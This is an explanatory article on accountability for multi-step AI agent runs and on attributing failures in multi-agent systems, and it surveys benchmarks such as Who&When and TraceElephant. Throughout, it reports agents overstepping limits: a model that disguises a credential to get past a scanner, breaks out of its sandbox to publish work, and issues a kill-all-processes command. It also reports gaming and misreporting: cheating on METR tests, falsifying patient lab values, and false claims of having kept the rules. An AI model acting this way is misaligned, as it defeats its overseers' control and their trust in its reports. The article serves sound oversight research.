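# Accountability for whole agent trajectories and transparency of coordination among AI agents

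## What trajectories, traces and accountability are

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out with a tool such as a search engine or a payment system, reads the result and chooses again. A run can take a dozen steps or thousands, and the agent may exchange messages with other agents. If the run ends badly, somebody will ask what went wrong and who has to answer for it. An inquiry into a single output, such as a mistranslated sentence, can start from the output itself, but an agent's final result may show no sign of the cause, which may lie many steps back or in another agent's message.

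Trajectory-level accountability means holding someone to account for the whole sequence of steps an agent takes. Multi-agent coordination transparency means that an outsider can establish what each agent told each other agent, and what the agents did as a result. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey posted as a preprint in February, lists both among the gaps in existing research.

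### From the loop to the record

Raza and colleagues write one turn of the agent loop as two operations:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ)  and  sₜ₊₁ = Update(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here sₜ is the agent's state at step t, which includes its working memory and whatever it has retrieved. The agent chooses using π, which gives every possible action a probability, and draws its action aₜ from that distribution. It then receives an observation oₜ, such as a search result, and uses it to form the next state. Because the agent draws its actions at random, a second run from the same starting point can go differently. And because each state builds on the last, a wrong entry at one step remains part of what the agent acts on until something corrects it.

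A *step* is one action by one agent: a message, a tool call or a decision. A *trajectory* is everything that an agent or group of agents did and observed in one run, in order.

In an invented example, a company lets three agents handle its supplier payments. Agent R reads the suppliers' mail, agent B prepares payments and agent C checks them. One run of twelve steps ends with 48,000 euros in the wrong account. At step 3, R copies an outdated account number. At step 8, R tells B that the number is confirmed, without having checked it. At step 10, C compares the payment with R's note instead of the supplier register, and approves it. At step 11, B pays, and nobody can reverse the payment.

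The trajectory consists of all twelve steps and what the agents read along the way. The *trace* is the record someone kept of it, also commonly called a "transcript" when it covers a single agent's run. Practitioners mostly do not distinguish the trace from the trajectory. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" interchangeably for the complete record of a trial in its engineering guidance on testing agents. A practitioners' guide, *evals faq*, defines a trace as the complete record from the user's query to the final response, across all agents and tools. Using the terms interchangeably does little harm in a test environment that logs everything, but when someone has to answer for a loss, it hides the possibility that the record is incomplete or false.

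Anthropic distinguishes an agent's transcript from the outcome, which it defines as the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

In the payment run, the message at step 8 belongs in the trace because R did send it, but its content is false. A reader who has only the agents' messages would conclude that R had checked the number. A reader who also has the tool calls would see that R looked nothing up before step 8 and could infer that no check took place, provided that the log captured every tool call. An event missing from a trace may have happened without being recorded. Many traces also contain the model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while reasoning and before it acts. This text needs the same caution because, as Raza and colleagues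 point out, it may not correspond to the model's internal reasoning.

### How agents come to interact

A *multi-agent system* consists of several agents that affect one another, by design or not. A *channel* is any means by which one agent's action can reach another, such as a message, a shared file, or a database entry that both can read. Agents *coordinate* when their actions depend on one another in a way that serves a joint result. They *collude* when that coordination serves their tasks or goals but breaks the rules they are under or goes against the intentions of their *principals*, the people or organisations they act for. How much an outsider can learn about any of this depends a good deal on how the agents came into contact.

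Often one agent directs the others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines failed runs of systems including Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator works with a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. The orchestrator's instructions are a natural place to begin an inquiry, but they will not settle it if a subordinate agent returned a wrong result that the orchestrator merely passed on.

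Other systems consist of peers with fixed roles, like the three payment agents. Raza and colleagues name ChatDev, AutoGen and CAMEL as examples of systems whose agents coordinate on a task. In ChatDev, the agents play the staff of a software company. To understand such a team, an investigator has to inspect the messages, establish which agent made which decision, and look for patterns that appear only in the team as a whole. The division of roles also creates a weakness. C's check is useful only if it is independent of R's work, but at step 10 it relies on that work.

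Agents may also belong to different owners. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) considers open systems, in which different organisations control the agents, and the agents may have different goals and no rules of interaction set in advance. Its fictional case is an earthquake relief operation with robots and drones from several countries. One mapping drone's battery check does not account for temperature, probably because the donor country has a warm climate, and the drone crashes in cold weather. The supervisor finds this out by questioning the drone and its operator. Finding the cause would be harder between competing firms, since each would hold its own part of the record and might have reasons to withhold it.

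Finally, agents that their operators meant to isolate can find each other, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026 on unsanctioned message boards. Nobody planned such a channel, so quite possibly nobody arranged to log it, yet the messages on it can matter a great deal. In the experiments of *The Troy Moment* (2026), which gave agents impossible tasks, evidence spread from one agent to another through message boards. The paper recommends that evaluators track whether an agent rejects, verifies or amplifies its peers' claims. By that standard, B's handling of R's message at step 8 is more interesting than the message itself, because B adopted the claim and acted on it.

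These arrangements mix. An orchestrator inside one firm may well negotiate with a supplier's agent that answers to another.

### Accountability as a relation

People use the word "accountability" loosely, usually as praise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens compared the concept to a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

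The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. It need not be the party that gave the actor its task; a court, for example, judges officials who never worked for it. Accountability has three stages: the actor informs the forum, the two debate the account, and the forum judges. This happens after the fact, but an actor who expects questions will often adjust its conduct beforehand.

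Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of facing them distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who can obtain redress without the power to punish, and would imply that forums only find fault. Consequences may be fines or prison, but also bad publicity. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to act.

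In the case of the 48,000 euros, the actor might be the company's head of finance and the forum its auditor. The head of finance has to explain why C could approve a payment without checking the supplier register. The auditor can ask for the log, challenge the explanation and report to the board, which can then act.

It is less clear whether R, B or C could be the actor, because Bovens had officials and public bodies in mind. Cranefield and Oren ask what it would take for software agents to give accounts and demand them. In their earthquake story, an unmapped obstacle delays a supply robot, and the human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial map. The robot replies that a rule allowed this only if its latest map was at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour for all the robots. This exchange includes an account, questions, a judgement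 and a remedy that changes later conduct, and it suits software well. A fine would not suit R, which has neither money nor a career to lose. An agent can therefore give the account and be corrected, but someone with assets has to bear the loss.

Organisations had a related problem long before AI agents did. When a policy fails, outsiders often cannot tell who contributed what, because so many people handled it. Bovens discusses this "problem of many hands" and four ways a forum can respond. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, let the person at the top answer for everyone, hold any one member answerable for the whole, or judge each individual by his or her actual contribution. He thinks holding any one member answerable is fair only in special cases, such as small collegiate bodies. He finds judging individual contributions morally far more adequate than making the top, or any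 member, answer for all, but it also demands the most evidence. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, counts "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" as part of accountability itself. With a team of agents, most of those facts can only come from the trace.

### Transparency, explanation and liability

Transparency gives a forum information to use, but does not ensure that a forum exists. The payment company could publish its complete log without anyone reading it. Bovens therefore calls open government a prerequisite of accountability, not a synonym for it. Cranefield and Oren describe finer distinctions drawn by Jonathan Fox, who reviewed the evidence on human institutions and found that neither transparency nor accountability necessarily produces the other. Fox calls transparency "opaque" when an institution only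 gives access to existing information. When others can also demand explanations, transparency is "clear" and soft accountability begins. Hard accountability also requires the power to sanction or compensate.

Raza and colleagues use "transparency" more broadly, to cover interpretability (how far a human can understand a model's internal mechanisms), explainability (the ability to give users meaningful reasons for an output) and auditability (support for verification). An explanation in this sense belongs to the informing stage, since it can be given to anyone and creates no obligations. It can also be wrong. If someone asked R why it had confirmed the account number, R could produce a fluent answer that the tool calls contradict. The survey recommends treating such self-reports as hypotheses and testing them against the trace.

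Liability, in a classification by Melvin Dubnick that Cranefield and Oren summarise, covers conduct that people assess against rules carrying sanctions for non-compliance, whatever the actor's position in an organisation. It can arise without anyone giving an account. The payment company would normally still owe its supplier the money, however well it explained step 3. A team can also be held to account without being liable, as when an internal review questions it, finds fault and changes its procedures although no one has a legal claim.

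### What the survey found missing

Raza and colleagues searched the literature from 2017 to 2025 and found two bodies of work with little overlap. Surveys of explainable AI deal mostly with models that turn one input into one output. Surveys of agents cover planning, tools and memory, but discuss transparency only briefly. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, contrasts a decade of explanation methods, which related inputs to outputs under a fixed decision structure, with agents, whose behaviour unfolds over many steps.

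The gap is widest where several agents work together. The survey rates how well eight families of interpretability methods cover each part of an agent system, and six of them have no coverage of multi-agent interaction. Causal intervention, in which the investigator changes one element and compares the results, has limited coverage. Provenance graphs, which link actions, tools and agents into a history, have moderate coverage. The survey also maps agent components to the EU AI Act and two management standards, and its entry for multi-agent coordination reads "Gap in current regulations". As a remedy, it proposes a standard record for each decision, called the Minimal Explanation Packet.

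These ratings are judgments based on the literature, not test results. The survey acknowledges this. It also notes that most of the methods it covers concern single agents, and that no user study or deployment has yet shown that its framework improves transparency. *Accountable Deployment of Agentic AI Demands Layered, System-Level Interpretability*, a position paper by Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, argues much the same, but it shares an author with the survey and so adds little independent support.

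*Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025) is better corroboration because it came earlier and from a different field, the simulation of networks of up to 100 learning agents. It finds that existing accountability frameworks assume a single system with a clear point of control. In a network, small errors by individual agents can add up to a large effect that an audit of any one agent would miss. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes a "process-level accountability gap" for agents built on language models, because a score for the final answer doesn't show whether the tool calls were justified or which step caused a failure.

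According to *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026), closing the gap would require a party that was not present at the run to be able to reconstruct it from evidence it can check for itself. An auditor who holds only the bank statement and C's approval cannot do this for the 48,000 euros, because in those two documents R's copying error at step 3 looks the same as a typing error by B at step 11 would.

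## Why a whole trajectory is harder to judge than a single output

Raza and colleagues write that an agent's risks and responsibilities depend on its trajectory rather than on a single output. Six premises support that claim, and some are stronger than others.

### Permissible steps can add up to a forbidden result

Suppose agent B may pay up to 10,000 euros without a second signature, and it settles a 48,000-euro invoice in five equal payments. Each payment is within the limit, so only someone who adds them up can see that B has avoided the second signature.

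OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods. During one task, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to extract them from the evaluation's backend. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer detected it, and openly told the user why. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved.

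Disguising a credential is probably suspicious enough in itself that a better rule for single steps would have caught it. But catching the split invoice requires a rule that covers several payments at once, and such a rule is already about trajectories.

*PASTABench* (2026) is based on the premise that agents' risks seldom appear as a single openly harmful response. It uses 1,139 multi-turn trajectories to test whether a monitor can tell, as a run unfolds, whether a danger is building up and what kind it is.

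### Whether a step was right depends on what the agent knew

B's payment at step 11 was defensible because B had R's confirmation and C's approval. C's action at step 10 was less defensible because C could have opened the supplier register. Both steps look routine in a log, so to see this difference a reviewer has to work out what each agent had seen, or could have looked up, by then.

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, turn this into a procedure. They split the user's goal into separate requirements. For each requirement, at each step, they record whether the agent's next action treats it as settled and whether the trace contains evidence that it is. They separate evidence in the agent's own text from evidence returned by tools, and they accept neither without a pointer to the passage. The method would flag R's confirmation at step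 8 as unsupported.

Not knowing a rule can be very different from ignoring it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in 13,968 runs across 97 workplace scenarios where an agent cannot fully complete its task without breaking a rule. Sometimes the user stated the rule, and sometimes it appeared only in an internal document that the task referred to. In some runs, the researchers also made the agent persistent by telling it to see the task through and using software to send it back to work whenever it stopped early.

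| Where the rule stood | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents mostly had not overlooked the document, though these rates alone do not show that. In 98.3% of the 1,016 document-rule violations with persistence, a tool had displayed the rule before the agent first used any of the work tools. In 87 of 98 such runs that a judge model examined, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting.

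The company needs to know what B knew so that it can decide whether to repair B, C or the procedure. That is a separate question from who bears the loss, which is what matters to the unpaid supplier. But "knew" is a doubtful word for a language model, since text can be in its input without affecting what it does, and its written reasoning may not match its actual processing. It is safer to say that the information was available to the agent. A complete trace can establish this, but whether the information affected what the agent did has to be inferred.

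### A correct result can come from a forbidden route

OpenAI's long-running model also took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a real improvement, and anyone who looked only at that result would have thought the model had done well. But its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, while the contest required a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then submitted its work publicly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later records cite it.

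*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how often something similar happens in customer service. It used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline bookings or shop orders for a simulated customer under a written policy. Three models attempted each task four times. A judge model then checked the runs against six conditions, such as whether the agent's actions followed the policy and whether its claims matched the data it had retrieved. Between 27% (GPT-5) and 78% (Mistral-Large-3 on airline tasks) of the runs that τ-bench counted as successes failed at least one condition. The extra conditions also changed the ranking on shop orders, where Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61% on the original score but lost by 16% to 27% once violations were counted.

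These rates count all violations equally, so they don't measure how often agents commit serious misconduct. An agent that misquotes a policy or leaves a customer's question unanswered fails the test, as does one that issues an unauthorized refund. Cao and colleagues list this as a limitation. They read all 131 flagged airline runs and confirmed about 94 to 95% of them. But the judge was GPT-5, one of the models under test, and reading the flagged runs cannot show how many violations it missed.

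*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety limit. In one, an agent has to invite 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model rewrote the laboratory values of the other 25 and described this as correcting data. Four judge models read each full trajectory and scored its severity from 0 to 5, with 3 or more meaning an intentional violation. Across 12 models, the share of runs scoring 3 or more ranged from 0.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 62.8% (Grok 4.20). The scenarios are designed to tempt agents into violations, and the paper warns against reading its figures as rates of incidents in real use.

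An agent that uses forbidden means can do harm even when its result looks good. In the case of the falsified patient list, the daily report would show that the agent had met its target, while patients who did not qualify would receive invitations to a medical trial.

### Errors carry forward

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the run. The chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ. At 99% reliability per step and 200 steps, that comes to

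0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134

so only about 13% of runs succeed. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps H that an agent can complete with a chosen success rate s:

H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without failing. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693, and its chance of completing 200 steps rises to 82%. Sinha and colleagues therefore read the formula optimistically, because a small gain in reliability per step makes a much longer run possible.

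They also stress that its assumptions are simplifications. Real agents correct some of their mistakes. For example, an agent may read a tool's error message, try again and complete the run successfully. More than 13% of runs can therefore succeed. But agents also build on mistakes, as C and B did with R's outdated account number.

To study the second tendency, Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple task. Each model received a list of words with a number for each, and had to keep a running total as the researchers named one word after another. The researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this affected larger models too. Even when the record contained no errors, accuracy fell somewhat as the record grew longer.

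Of these two effects, only the decline with length lowers the 13% share of error-free runs, because it occurs even in runs without errors. The tendency to build on earlier errors cannot lower that share, since an error-free run has none to build on, but it does make recovery less likely after the first error.

How much of this still applies is uncertain, because the experiments date from 2025 and the models in them that reasoned before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes. The 13% is therefore a poor forecast of how often a current agent will fail. The more durable point for someone assigning responsibility is that a verdict on step 11 depends on step 3, and that an error the agent later corrected deserves a different verdict from one it did not correct. Finding the error that decided the result is a separate research problem called failure attribution.

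### Nobody can run exactly the same trajectory twice

Engineers usually investigate a machine's failure by trying to reproduce it, but an agent's failure may not recur. When OpenAI replayed situations in which its model had misbehaved, it noted that the model would not necessarily take the same action each time, partly because of randomness and partly because OpenAI could not recreate the environment perfectly.

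In repeated trials on τ-bench's shop-order tasks, GPT-5 succeeded at least once in four attempts on 92% of the tasks, but all four times on only 58%. For Kimi-K2-Thinking, the figures were 83% and 31%. Some of the variation between attempts probably comes from the simulated customer, which is also a language model.

ODCV-Bench reduces the problem by setting its models to choose the most probable continuation each time, which removes much of the randomness. An investigator can also run the same task fifty times and report how often the failure occurs. Both methods help to establish what an agent tends to do, which is often what a developer wants to know, but they are less useful to an auditor asking about one payment on one day. If R skips the check in 15 of 50 reruns, the auditor learns how often R tends to skip it, but only the trace can show whether R skipped it that day.

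### Traces are too long to read

The median transcript in Unfinished-Bench was 74 kilobytes without persistence and 169 kilobytes with it. The longer one, for an everyday office task, would run to about 28,000 words if it were ordinary English prose. OpenAI describes models whose actions may unfold over days or weeks. Participants in a workshop of thirty specialists said that an agent may also act faster than any person could review (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*).

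Auditors search and sample a company's ledger instead of reading every entry, and they can now hand the reading to another AI model. This is a serious objection to the claim that a whole trajectory is harder to judge than a single output, and most of the research in this section depends on the objection being at least partly right. Lee and colleagues, for example, used program code to detect violations and a language model to work out how they came about.

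*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models read traces. It contains 1,000 artificial trajectories, each labelled safe or unsafe as a whole, and people checked every label. In some, a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later. GPT-5.4 recognised 87% of the unsafe trajectories, but almost a third of the trajectories it flagged were safe. It was much worse at diagnosis, identifying the source of the risk, from eight categories, in 33.6% of the unsafe trajectories and the type of failure, from 14 categories, in 13.5%. A small model specialised in this kind of work identified the source in 46.8%.

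Newer models may well do better, but these trajectories average only nine turns and about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), roughly a tenth the length of the longer transcripts in Unfinished-Bench. In ODCV-Bench, at least three of the four judge models agreed on 96.5% of the trajectories. This shows that the judges were consistent, but they could still have been wrong.

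A trajectory's length makes it harder to judge, but this problem can shrink as readers improve. Even a perfect reader, though, would have to look at all five payments to judge the split invoice.

### Judging only the outcome

A simpler option is to ignore the route and judge only what the agent achieved. This takes little work and doesn't depend on the agent's own account, which can be false. In 12 of 20 judged violations in Unfinished-Bench, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had kept the rules. Lee and colleagues caught such cases because their code checked the tools' audit logs and the state of the server after the run for off-limits changes.

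The best argument for judging outcomes is that a broad enough definition of the outcome will include many violations, but it is hard to know beforehand what to include. Checking only whether the task was completed can be worse than no check. Unfinished-Bench was designed so that every agent that kept the rules fell short of its goal. A score for completed tasks would therefore have ranked the rule-breakers first.

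METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, ran into this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. It considers a model to be cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

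| How METR treats runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its normal practice | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours |

METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement. One problem is that the test contains few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so the verdicts on a few runs can change the estimate substantially. Still, the largest figure comes from accepting the model's final output and ignoring how the model produced it. OpenAI had a contractual right to review METR's post before publication, although METR states that the review changed none of its conclusions.

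The pattern extends beyond one model. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the findings, counts runs on long tasks that looked successful although the agent had cheated, for example by hacking the evaluation. More generally, METR found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them.

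A reviewer who looks only at outcomes will also overlook near misses. OpenAI's long-running model, stuck with commands that would not finish, once issued an instruction to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine it was using. The instruction timed out and nothing happened. If it had gone through, the same decision would have caused an incident.

### Judging each step separately

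The other shortcut is to examine the steps one at a time. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), for example, classifies a trajectory as unsafe if at least one action the agent carried out violates a safety criterion. Such a rule catches the contest submission and the falsified patient records, whatever the final result. Unlike outcome checks, checks on single steps can also run before the action. Checking the account number against the supplier register at step 11 would have saved the 48,000 euros.

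Reviewing each step separately would not stop the five payments of 9,600 euros. It can also miss what an agent failed to do, because a skipped check leaves no step to examine. Cao and colleagues had to count these omissions separately, by comparing each run with a list of the actions the task required. Sometimes no step is obviously at fault. Zhu and colleagues describe a medical system whose referrals to palliative care diverge because of how it weights its memory and hands work from one component to another.

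Step-by-step judgement can also mistake permitted actions for violations. Many tools in Unfinished-Bench have an emergency option that the rules allow only in certain situations, such as while an incident is open. The command is the same whether or not there is an incident, so a judge needs the surrounding facts to tell whether its use was allowed. The judge in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* therefore receives the original request and the visible history of the run, which means it reads the trajectory even if it judges one step at a time.

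After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI paused internal access and added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work continues. OpenAI also wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and made sessions easier for users to inspect. It then restored limited access.

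There is little evidence that this works. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and that the ones they missed were low in severity. It gives no counts or false alarm rate, though it acknowledges that the first version was deliberately cautious and says it has since worked to reduce needless interruptions. By 20 July, several weeks after restoring access, the company had observed no serious circumvention of its safeguards, which is encouraging only to the extent that its monitoring would have detected one.

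## Finding the step and the agent that caused a failure

Once the 48,000 euros have gone to the wrong account, the company's developers will want to know which of the twelve steps to repair. Failure attribution is the problem of identifying the agent and the step responsible from the trace of a failed run. The answer depends on what "responsible" means, and two published definitions lead to different results for the same payment.

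### The earliest correction and the point of no return

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a definition that much later work has adopted. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake at step t, replace it with a correct action, leave everything before it unchanged and let the later steps change accordingly. Call the result τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if the run now succeeds. Several mistakes may pass this test, so the definition picks the earliest:

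t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

The responsible agent is the one that acted at t*. "Correction rule" is a convenient name for this definition.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point of no return instead. Write τ≤ₜ for the first t steps of the run and τ′ for a way of continuing from there. The decisive step is the earliest one after which every feasible continuation fails:

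t* = min { t : Z(τ≤ₜ followed by τ′) = 1 for every feasible τ′ }

Four steps of the payment run matter here.

| Step | Would correcting it have saved the payment? | Could the agents still have saved it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| 3: R copies the outdated number | Yes | Yes |
| 8: R says it has confirmed the number | Yes | Yes |
| 10: C approves without opening the supplier register | Yes | Yes, if B had checked |
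| 11: B pays | Yes | No |

The correction rule picks the first "yes" in the middle column, R at step 3, and the point-of-no-return rule picks the first "no" in the right-hand column, B at step 11. Neither rule picks C, although catching a wrong account number was C's job.

However, Chen and colleagues depart from their formula when they explain their rule in words. They write that if a later agent is explicitly responsible for checking and correcting earlier mistakes, the decisive step is the one where it fails to do so. In their example, one agent invents a fact, a verifier misses it two steps later, and they attribute the failure to the verifier. By that standard, the answer is C at step 10. The formula gives the same answer only if a check by B doesn't count as feasible, for instance because B pays whatever C has approved.

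The formula also fits poorly with tasks in which nothing is irreversible. An agent answering a research question can reconsider until it submits the answer, so the formula, read literally, would nearly always pick a step close to the end. Yet in two of the three systems that Chen and colleagues studied, annotators mostly marked steps near the beginning as decisive. They presumably treated a failure as inevitable once it had become very likely.

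The correction rule suits a developer who wants to know where the trouble began, but it can leave other faults in place. If R had copied the right number at step 3, the money would have arrived, but C's check would still have been worthless the next time a wrong number came from another source. The point-of-no-return rule shows where the last safeguard has to go, in this case directly before B's payment. It is a poor guide to blame, because B's payment was defensible. Neither rule is enough to divide responsibility among several agents.

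### Who&When, the 2025 starting point

To test whether a language model can find the agent and step that caused a failure, Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems in a test set called Who&When. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, one for each question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The remaining system, Magentic-One, has an orchestrator and specialised agents, and it supplied 58 logs of up to 130 steps. All the tasks were questions people might ask an assistant, and most required searching the web and combining the results.

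Three experts on AI agents divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they identified the agent and step that caused the failure, gave a reason, and noted whether they were sure. They discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, then checked one another's annotations. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, partly because annotators sometimes had to visit the same websites as the agent to check whether the information was there.

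The written instructions for annotators do not quite match the formal definition. If several agents had made mistakes, the annotator had to choose the agent whose mistake was most serious, whereas the formula selects the earliest decisive mistake. The annotator also had to name an agent when none had made an obvious mistake. In the payment run, an annotator following these instructions could easily choose C. The procedure did not include rerunning a task with the supposed error corrected, so the labels are expert opinions about what a correction would have achieved.

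Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of having GPT-4o find the agent and the step that the annotators had chosen:

- The model reads the whole log at once and names both.
- The model reads the log step by step, says after each step whether it contains a mistake, and stops at the first one it finds.
- In a binary search, the model says which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

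The figures below are simple averages over short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Different methods produced the best results for the agent (53.5%) and the step (14.2%), and the step result is barely better than guessing. Reading the whole log helps a model identify the agent because it can compare what all the agents did. A model that reads step by step has to judge each step before it has read how the run ends. In the payment run, it would probably have no reason to flag step 3, where R copies an account number.

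Finding the agent is also easier than finding the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in a run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. If the correct label were agent R at step 3, a method that chose R at step 8 would get credit for the agent but not for the step.

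Accuracy fell as the logs grew longer and was close to zero for all three methods on logs of 93 to 130 steps. The results are somewhat better if near misses count. On the Magentic-One logs, the whole-log method picked a step within five steps of the labelled one in 43% of cases, which would at least give a developer a place to start reading. Replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, did not consistently improve the results.

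### What the investigator can see

A Who&When log contains what the agents wrote, but not the exact instructions and context each agent received beforehand. Chen and colleagues reviewed the 184 cases and concluded that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from such a log. In the payment example, a record of outputs would contain C's approval, but the record would also need to include C's input to show that C had received R's note and nothing from the supplier register.

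TraceElephant is a second test set, built from 220 failed runs of three systems: Magentic-One, the team-building algorithm CaptainAgent, and SWE-Agent, which repairs software. It includes each agent's full input and output, the results of tool calls where available, the design of the system, and the means to run the system again. In the most successful approach that relied on the trace alone, a model used simple tools to move through the trace and open selected steps.

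With only the outputs available, this approach found the right agent in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. With the full trace, it reached 66% and 30%. The paper's headline 76% improvement in finding the step is the relative increase from 17% to 30%. Both versions used the same model, GPT-4o, so a better model cannot explain the gain. This comparison is the best evidence so far that failure attribution depends heavily on what the system's owner chose to record.

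Adding reruns brought the step figure to 33%. The method proposed up to three candidate steps, replayed the run up to each one, and changed the agent's input to steer it away from the suspected error. It then checked the next three steps for signs of improvement. It stopped there because the researchers had found that a good correction often did not save a run whose problems lay in the system's design. The replay can therefore support a suspicion about a step but cannot establish that correcting the step would have made the run succeed.

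Later errors were also easier to attribute in Magentic-One's runs. Attribution succeeded for 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 8% in the first. A bad plan made at the start may look reasonable until a search based on it fails much later.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, returned to the Who&When logs with a more elaborate method. A model first lists everything in the log that looks slightly wrong, then graphs which steps depended on which and uses the graph to choose a suspect step. A second model writes corrected versions of the steps and estimates how each correction would have changed the final answer. The method moves forwards and backwards along the graph from the suspect step and keeps the steps whose correction seems to bring the answer closer to the right one.

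This method found the labelled step in 44.8% of the short logs and 20.7% of the long ones, averaged over six models. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 32.3% and 16.7%. Wang and colleagues also tried the 2025 methods with newer models, which helped less than one might expect. Reading step by step, GPT-5 found the labelled step in 27.8% of the short logs and 13.8% of the long ones, compared with 25.5% and 7.0% for GPT-4o in the original experiment.

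| Source and test | What the method had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Who&When | Outputs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, TraceElephant | Outputs and the correct answer | 54% | 17% |
| The same | Full trace and the correct answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same | Full trace, the correct answer and short reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, Who&When, short logs | Outputs and the correct answer | not reported | 44.8% |
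| Wang and colleagues, Who&When, long logs | Outputs and the correct answer | not reported | 20.7% |

These rows show progress, but they can't be ranked against each other because the test sets, models and definitions differ. Most of them also depend on having the correct answer to the task. SWE-Agent has no reference answer, so the pass or fail result of the software tests was used instead. A developer testing a system usually has a correct answer or test result, but someone investigating a live failure may not. Without the correct answer, the figures for the full trace fall to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step.

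Some published results may not be reproducible. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) reported accuracies of 57.6% in identifying the agent and 29.4% in identifying the step on Who&When. Its method, FAMAS, reruns a failed task many times and looks for actions that appear more often in the failures than in the successes. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce FAMAS and three other methods that had no runnable code available, but could not get results consistent with the published ones.

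### Rerunning with one step changed

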